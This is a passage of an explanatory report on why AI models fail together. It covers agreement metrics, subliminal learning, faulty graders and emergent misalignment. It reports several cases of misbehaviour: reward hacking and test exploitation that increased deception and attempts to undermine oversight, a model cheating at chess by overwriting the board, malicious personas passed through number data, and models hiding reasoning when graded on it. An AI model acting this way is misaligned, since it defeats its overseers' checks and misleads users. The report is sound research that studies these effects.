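Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a score called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to fix this. It has the same form as kappa, with two changes:

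- The observed term is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over the options of *p*₁ × *p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the two models give to that option. The score uses the average over all questions.
- The expected term is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × 1/(*m* − 1), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *m* is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers match.

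If A and B are always certain of their answers, they match on 78 + 6 = 84 questions. The expected term is 0.72 + 0.02/3, or 0.727, so CAPA is (0.84 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.727), or about 0.41. It would be 0.49 if all eight joint errors matched and 0.20 if none did. Using probabilities also helps when two models are nearly undecided. If one gives "yes" a probability of 51% and the other 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are almost the same.

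All three measures allow in some way for the models' accuracy, but none allows for some questions being harder than others.

### How often models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models across three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. In the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

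| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The guessing rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed on errors more often than guessing would produce, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. In Kim and colleagues' regression, a shared developer raised agreement on errors on Hugging Face by about 7 percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

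On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no stated relationship between the two models. A buyer who used one to verify the other would have had almost no check on its errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Not all of this gap is error, because sensible employers should agree to some extent about who is unsuitable.

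Such correlations are easier to interpret when converted into an effective number, which is how many independent judges a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and a larger panel of similar models would be worth at most about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, against 71.8% for its best member. The majority of nine independent judges with the same accuracy as these models would have been right on about 94%.

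Unanimity was still a useful sign of accuracy. All nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall. They agreed on the same wrong label for the other 29 items, which would almost never have happened if the models had been independent. Statistical methods that gave more weight to the better models recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

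### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Models' errors on questions about the future are also strongly correlated, partly because of how researchers define the error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and the error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The errors correlated at 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude. By the formula, an average of the three forecasts was worth about 1.2 independent ones.

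Some models may have learnt the outcomes in training, so Spiro excluded the questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, leaving 414. The mean correlation hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

A more serious problem is that the models' errors all depend on the same outcome. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would both miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction each time, so their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither is biased towards "yes" or "no". When an unlikely event happens, every reasonable forecaster misses in the same direction. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore reflect more than what the models have in common. Better evidence of a shared tendency is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

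Spiro suggests that the models took their biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT appeared, the models and the human forecasters on Metaculus had a similar pattern of bias across topics, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

### The objection from hard questions

A general objection is that agents may fail together simply because some questions are hard, as with forecasts of surprising events. Suppose half of a company's invoices are printed and half are handwritten. Each agent misreads 5% of the printed ones and 45% of the handwritten ones. The agents have no training in common, and their errors are independent within each kind of invoice.

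Each agent's overall error rate is 25%. Two independent agents with that rate would both be wrong on 6.25% of invoices, but these two are both wrong on 10.25%, which gives a correlation of 0.21. Someone who saw only the pooled results might conclude that the agents shared a fault. When difficulty is the only cause of the correlation, ρ equals the variance of the error rate across cases divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

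People don't share weights or a training set in the way that models can, so human results show how much the difficulty of a task may correlate errors on its own. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) found that three people labelling images were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. They were all wrong 2.7 times as often when judging the emotion in video clips or forecasting world events.

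Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other causes of correlated errors by using human disagreement to measure difficulty. He sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors among the pairs within each group. The shuffle keeps only the correlation that comes from difficulty, as measured by these groups. The average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. On this measure, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlation, or 13.5% when he used ten groups instead of three.

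This is evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive. An item can be easy for people and hard for every model, perhaps because the models learnt the same misleading association from the same text. Kohli's method counts such an item as a shared error, whereas a method that infers difficulty from the models' own answers counts it as a hard question.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The usual way to infer difficulty from the answers is an item-response model, which psychologists developed for marking exams. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer depends on the ability of the candidate and on the question:

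*P*(correct) = *F*(*a* × ability + *d*)

*d* is higher for easier questions, and *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter version uses both. *F* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A computer program estimates all these numbers from a table of which models got which questions right.

The analyst then subtracts each predicted probability of success from the actual result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference is called the residual. When two models both get a question wrong, each has a residual of −0.1 if its predicted probability was 0.1, but −0.95 if it was 0.95, so a joint failure counts for more when both models were expected to succeed. The correlation between two models' residuals therefore measures how much they fail together beyond what ability and difficulty predict.

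Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. (Garg worked on both papers.) Once the analysis allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues then showed why this may not mean that the models err independently. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models appeared almost unrelated, which is implausible for models from one company. The analysis had no other models for comparison, so it treated questions that all of them got wrong as very hard. As Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions, the correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models share the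 same weaknesses. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint failure.

On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to detect any dependence. The results were clearer for the larger and more varied set from Hugging Face, where the models fell into two groups. These groups matched where the models came from, such as a common family or contributor, rather than strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real monoculture.

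*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a non-peer-reviewed working paper from the website Future Shock, reports a similar result on a larger scale. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA score was 0.498. After a two-parameter adjustment for difficulty, the median residual correlation was −0.018. These are different statistics, so the drop does not measure exactly how much of the overlap is due to difficulty, but a residual so close to zero suggests that difficulty could account for most of it. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had enough questions in common to be compared. The warning from Jo and colleagues also applies, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers.

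Zinner also ran ten models on 1,500 new questions and found that a small positive dependence between models from different families remained after the adjustment. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' results, which models failed together had almost nothing to do with who developed them. In a separate test, seriously conflicting instructions made joint failures about 4.3 times as frequent. A low average dependence between models on ordinary questions therefore does not guarantee that they will stay independent when they all receive unusual input.

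### Copies of one model in a card game

Beaumaster and Schrater tested models released in 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from the others. In their version, each player followed one of two hidden conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour meant "play the newest card it applies to" and a hint about rank meant "keep these cards". Convention B swapped these meanings. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. Three copies of the same model observed each player.

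For players who had received a hint, and about whom there was therefore some evidence, the results were as follows.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

In the last column, the effective number is instead the number of independent observers of the same accuracy that would all be wrong as often as the three actual ones were, which is ln *P*(all three wrong) / ln *p*. Opus made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but every copy made most of the same errors. When one copy of Opus misread a player, three others did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Giving Opus much more time to reason made no real difference.

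Over all players, with or without a hint, three copies of Opus were all wrong 18.6 times as often as independent observers would be. An item-response model suggested that most of this came from difficulty, since difficulty and accuracy alone predicted a factor of about 11. The actual rate was 1.66 times that prediction, and Beaumaster and Schrater attribute the excess to errors specific to Opus. They found no such excess for GPT-5.4-mini or for the weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5.

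Some of what is attributed to difficulty may be a shared habit. About a quarter of the players received no hint, and for these players most copies of every model answered "A", the convention listed first in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the definitions of A and B, the answers mostly stayed with the letter, not the definition. If such a player used B, nearly every copy was wrong, and an item-response model would classify that player as difficult. But there was nothing to work out, and copies guessing at random would not have failed together.

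### Why shared difficulty still weakens a vote

Even if the correlation comes from difficult invoices rather than a fault the agents share, their agreement is still weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Eleven independent agents that each erred 25% of the time would produce a wrong majority on 3.4% of invoices. In the example with handwriting, the average error rate is also 25%, but the majority is wrong on 18% of invoices. Voting corrects almost every mistake on printed invoices, where the agents rarely err anyway, but the majority is still wrong on 37% of the handwritten ones.

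The reason is that joint failures depend far more on the worst cases than on the average. If each agent's probability of error on a case is *p*ₜ, the chance that *n* agents are all wrong on it is *p*ₜ^*n*. The average of *p*ₜ^*n* over all cases is at least the average error rate raised to the power *n*, with equality only when every case is equally hard. For three agents in the example, the average chance that all are wrong is 4.6%, while the average error rate cubed is 1.6%.

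*Odds Law* (2026) shows that as more agents vote, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If each agent had a 45% chance of getting a handwritten invoice wrong, a large enough majority would almost always get it right. If the chance were 55%, each additional agent would make the majority more likely to be wrong. Correlation makes accuracy improve more slowly as agents are added, but it sets a permanent limit only if there are cases that each agent is more likely to get wrong than right.

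When there are many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if fewer than half the agents are right. If 40% of agents read a smudged total correctly and the rest make a wide variety of mistakes, the correct total still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) therefore puts the limit on voting accuracy at the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. A smudge that makes a 1 look like a 7 to every agent is much worse than one that makes the whole number illegible, because it leads them all to the same wrong total.

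The cause of the correlation matters mainly when someone tries to reduce it. If copies of a model share a habit, agents with other training may not have it. In the Hanabi test, observers from different Claude models were less accurate on average than copies of Opus, but the share of cases in which all three misread a player who had received a hint was 7.5%, compared with 9.0% for the copies. The gain was modest, which would make sense if some cases were hard for all the models. If the scan of an invoice is too smudged to read, agents with different training won't help, and the company needs a cleaner scan or a call to the supplier.

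## How a fault in shared training reaches many agents

In the Hanabi test, most copies of every model answered "A" when they had no evidence about a player. The models came from two companies, so shared weights can't explain the habit. Where a fault enters training determines which agents get it. A common mistake in web text can reach models from rival companies. A faulty grader mainly affects the models that one developer trains with it, at least until somebody trains another model on their outputs. Agents can also pass errors to one another in messages, but a fault from training is in every agent before the first message.

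### Overlapping source data

Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text. Suppose 70% of web passages about a tax rule state it wrongly, all in the same way, and a model assigns probability *p* to the wrong version and 1 − *p* to the correct one. Its average loss on these passages is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Two companies that each collect their own copy of the web will push their models towards that value, even if they share no code, staff or weights.

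The effect on agreement depends on how the agents pick their words. If 70% of the relevant passages in the source text state the rule wrongly, and each agent draws at random from matching probabilities, both agents state it wrongly 49% of the time and they disagree 42% of the time, so comparing their answers would soon reveal the problem. At temperature 0, each agent always picks the more probable version, so both are wrong every time and they never disagree. Real models also generalise from related passages, and later fine-tuning may correct the rule, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

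### A common teacher

Distillation can copy mistakes because the student's training treats the teacher's answers as correct. If a teacher adds 10% tax to totals that already include it, and three companies fine-tune their models on its worked invoices, all three models learn to do the same. Checking the examples and deleting the bad ones may not be enough to stop a student from inheriting a teacher's faults. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

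Their best-known experiment used lists of numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls."
2. They show it a few numbers and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more, of at most three digits each.
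3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal far more than before, although its training data contained only numbers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies had transferred malicious personas this way, as well as animal preferences.

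Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move in a direction aligned with the teacher.

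A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and the student still has the original weights. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

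Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become. It also assumes that the teacher's weights were altered, but the owl teacher was only given an instruction.

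*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews several explanations of what carries the trait. One is that the signal is in a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Hiding those tokens from the student removes most of the transfer. Another is that a model internally links some words to some numbers, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. There is also evidence that the teacher's instruction works much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector.

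### How far subliminal learning reaches

Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher and student need a common starting point. They used small open models, mainly from the Pythia family because it has versions that differ only in initial weights or the order of training data. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs |
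|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in the probability the student assigns to the teacher's animal. A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

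Tang and colleagues found that transfer between models was much easier with a different kind of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher would give each possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of the signal was easy to see in the teacher's probabilities, which were higher for animal names even where the text contained none. Deleting every mention of an animal from the training text would therefore not have removed this signal. When the researchers removed those names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished between two Pythia models of different sizes.

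For a while it was unclear whether subliminal learning mattered outside a narrow set of training choices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The rank sets how many independent directions the change can take. In their tests, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

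Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate, the size of the training steps, separately for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Full fine-tuning transferred the preference only with far more data. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so the effect is not just an artifact of LoRA. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights, which developers might use as a precaution, made the transfer stronger.

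Nief and colleagues also found that a trait can appear less often when the system prompt differs from the one used in training, which limits the practical danger. A Qwen student trained under its default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of responses when tested with the same prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. It did so in 19.9% of responses with a ChatGPT prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. A company that writes its own system prompt might therefore see little of a trait that its supplier's tests would have revealed, or see more of a trait that those tests would have missed.

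Results also vary between models and traits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer of a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the prompted version worked in only one of four models and failed for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes shifts more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. A test for only the teacher's exact trait could miss this shift.

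More serious traits can pass through unrelated data too. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess task, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained students on number sequences from that teacher, using its probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, a teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

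Skills can transfer as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. Students scored below their teachers in all the experiments.

The evidence is strongest for a teacher and students that share a base model. This arrangement is common because a developer can easily use one version of its model to write training data for the others. Students built on a different base model are less affected by hidden signals in numbers, but they can still copy the visible errors in a teacher's answers.

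### A common grader

*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a grading error in the model's training. In some tasks, the code that computed the reward had access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Anthropic generally tries not to base rewards on this reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out things a reviewer would want to see.

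The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets, but considered it plausible. The case is good evidence that one fault can reach several models, but not that the fault changed their behaviour.

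OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the effects of a faulty reward in much more detail. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

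The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was adding to it. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare responses to the same task that did and did not mention the creatures. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The reward was meant to favor a playful style, and creature metaphors evidently counted as playful.

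OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI said this suggested that the behavior had spread to responses without the prompt. Such a spread can happen because the same weights produce the responses in both conditions.

### Outputs that train the next model

The habit outlasted the Nerdy personality because OpenAI also used model-written responses as training data. OpenAI described a loop with five steps:

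1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in its next attempts.
4. Some of those attempts go into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on that data makes the model use the word even more readily.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once users could no longer choose Nerdy. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

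GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to reduce these mentions. Such an instruction changes the model's output in one product but not its weights.

A simple model shows when such a loop dies down and when it runs away. It is an illustration, and OpenAI has not published the numbers that it would need. Let *f* be the share of a model's responses that contain the habit, and *f*₀ the share in fresh training material. A fraction α of the next model's training examples are reused outputs. The amplification *a* is how much more common the habit is among the outputs that developers keep than among all outputs. If the next model reproduces the habit as often as it appears in its training data, then

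*f*(next) = α*a*·*f* + (1 − α)*f*₀

When α*a* is below 1, the habit settles at the value that no longer changes from one generation to the next:

*f*(settled) = (1 − α)*f*₀ / (1 − α*a*)

When α*a* is 1 or more, the habit's frequency keeps growing. In the table, the habit starts in 0.1% of responses, *f*₀ is also 0.1%, and an assumed 30% of training examples are reused outputs.

| Amplification *a* | α*a* | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Settles at |
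|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.175% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.35% | 0.49% | 0.70% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.77% | 2.44% | Never |

The habit stays at 0.1% of responses when developers reuse a fair sample of outputs, and grows only when the selection of outputs favours it. The growth can be too slow to notice from one release to the next but obvious after a few releases. People will usually object long before the habit appears in every response.

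The model may also explain why OpenAI had to clean its data as well as its rewards. Suppose the habit has reached 2.44% of responses and the developer removes the bias, so that *a* falls from 4 to 1. The next generation still has the habit in 0.80% of its responses and the one after that in 0.31%, because they train on outputs from before the repair. If the developer instead filters every example of the habit out of the reused outputs, *a* is zero and the rate drops to 0.07% in one generation. Filtering out the word "goblin" is easy, but filtering is much harder when no particular word identifies the habit.

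An incentive can also pass from model to model after a developer has dropped it. According to its risk assessment, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview at an early stage on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had trained on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic named this as the main indirect pressure it knew of on how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks. It did not measure how much of the old incentive remained.

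### The choice of tasks and examples

Developers also decide which tasks a model practises, and some use a formula to do so. A common approach is to concentrate on tasks the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Each task can be weighted by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's measured success rate. This weight is highest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the model always passes or always fails. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to language models. DAPO, a training method that ByteDance researchers published in 2025, simply discards any task on which all of the model's attempts get the same result.

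Such rules save a lot of computing time, but they rely on the grader. Suppose a grader passes an invoice total whenever it matches the largest number on the page. The model can earn the reward by copying that number, even though it is often not the correct total. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Measured success | Real success | Weight *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely uses the shortcut | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
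| It uses the shortcut in about half of its attempts | 50% | 5% | 0.25 |
| It nearly always uses the shortcut | 98% | 0% | 0.02 |
| It always uses the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The task's weight nearly triples while the model is learning the shortcut, so the model gets extra practice at the wrong method. The task then drops out of training because, according to the records, the model has mastered it.

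Repairing the grader at that point would not return the task to training. The model now fails the task every time, so its measured success rate is zero and the task's weight is still zero. Even if someone put the task back by hand, reinforcement learning would have no successful attempts to reward until the model happened to try something else. The developer would probably have to supply worked answers. If the developer measures success with one model and uses the resulting task list for a whole family of models, every model in the family misses the same practice.

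The choice of examples can carry a bias even when every example looks acceptable. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which begins with an existing set of prompts, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. A teacher computes how strongly it favours the preferred response, first with an instruction such as "You love owls" and then without it. The score is the difference:

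*w* = [ln *P*(preferred, with instruction) − ln *P*(rejected, with instruction)] − [ln *P*(preferred) − ln *P*(rejected)]

The researchers kept the pairs with the highest scores and trained a student on them. In many of the tests, the student acquired the preference even though the teacher wrote none of the data. A biased model that filters a public dataset could therefore influence everyone who trains on what remains, including developers who checked each example.

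### A narrow fault with broad effects

A fault in one part of a curriculum can also change a model's behaviour in areas that the curriculum never touched. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model had apparently responded to the bad intent that the examples implied, not just to the code.

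*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes a survey in which experts failed to predict this result.

OpenAI researchers found the same effect with other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other fields, and each set of answers made the model broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to find, had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

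A bad grader can also cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers, and misalignment increased as training went on. The graders supplied only a score, so the model had no malicious text to imitate. Reward hacking on real coding tasks, where the model exploited flaws in the tests, increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight but did not produce broad misalignment. Wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. The most dramatic results therefore come from data designed to be consistently bad, and ordinary mistakes in a training set may have milder effects.

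The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that bad examples make it act more like an unpleasant one. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They found a feature they called the "toxic persona" that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some of the reasoning models wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona.

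Two later studies support this account. Nadaf identified a set of persona-related directions in the activations of a 14-billion-weight model before any bad fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones made no difference. However, blocking the persona-related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. When Nadaf fine-tuned on insecure code, he could not reproduce the benefit of the security-course version, which gave at least as many misaligned answers.

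Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text connected with them. The search turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Most large collections of web text contain many such stories, so models from different companies may have learned similar characters that a fault in fine-tuning can bring out.

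In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model that was only told to act evil did not show this pattern. Presenting the same fine-tuning material as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect.

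They also compared the internal changes caused by different datasets. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice changed a model in similar ways, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical. The changes caused by bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When Li and colleagues tried to repair a model trained on the medical advice by removing the direction they had found with insecure code, the model became more misaligned. Models trained on the same faulty data may therefore respond to the same repair, but a repair that worked for one fault can make another worse.

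The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests, since bad data may bring out a harmful character most strongly on prompts that resemble the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could help predict which prompts would be affected. Anthropic, which favours a version of the persona account, is confident that its *persona selection model* explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but is less sure how complete the model is.

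A model could learn to write insecure code without its other behaviour changing. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) could train such a model only by adding a penalty for changes in its other behaviour. The version that changed broadly achieved a lower loss and was less easily disturbed, so ordinary training tends to find it first.

Emergent misalignment is hard to catch by comparing copies of a model, because an affected model still gives acceptable answers most of the time. Suppose five copies each independently have a 6% chance of giving a misaligned answer to any question. All five answer acceptably on about 73% of questions (0.94⁵), and on most of the rest only one copy gives a misaligned answer. That copy looks like the only faulty one, although all five have the same weights and the same fault.

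## How shared tendencies become failures of the whole system

When copies of a model work separately, a fault that shows up in one copy at a time does limited damage. When they share a codebase, hand each other work or vote, the same fault can bring down the whole system. Many agents may make the same choice at once, an error in one agent's output may pass into the next agent's work, or agents may give up their own view because most of the others hold a different one. Agents can make the same choice without any contact, but an error or a majority view spreads only through what they show one another.

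### Many agents making the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started together to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work that is later merged into the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

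Agents that act alike can overwhelm anything in limited supply. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute, and 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of using it in any minute. If they act independently, about 50 requests arrive each minute, give or take 7, and the service practically never overloads. If the same event prompts all of them, 1,000 requests arrive in one minute out of twenty, on average, and none arrive in the others. The average is still 50 requests a minute, so someone who looked only at average use would miss the danger.

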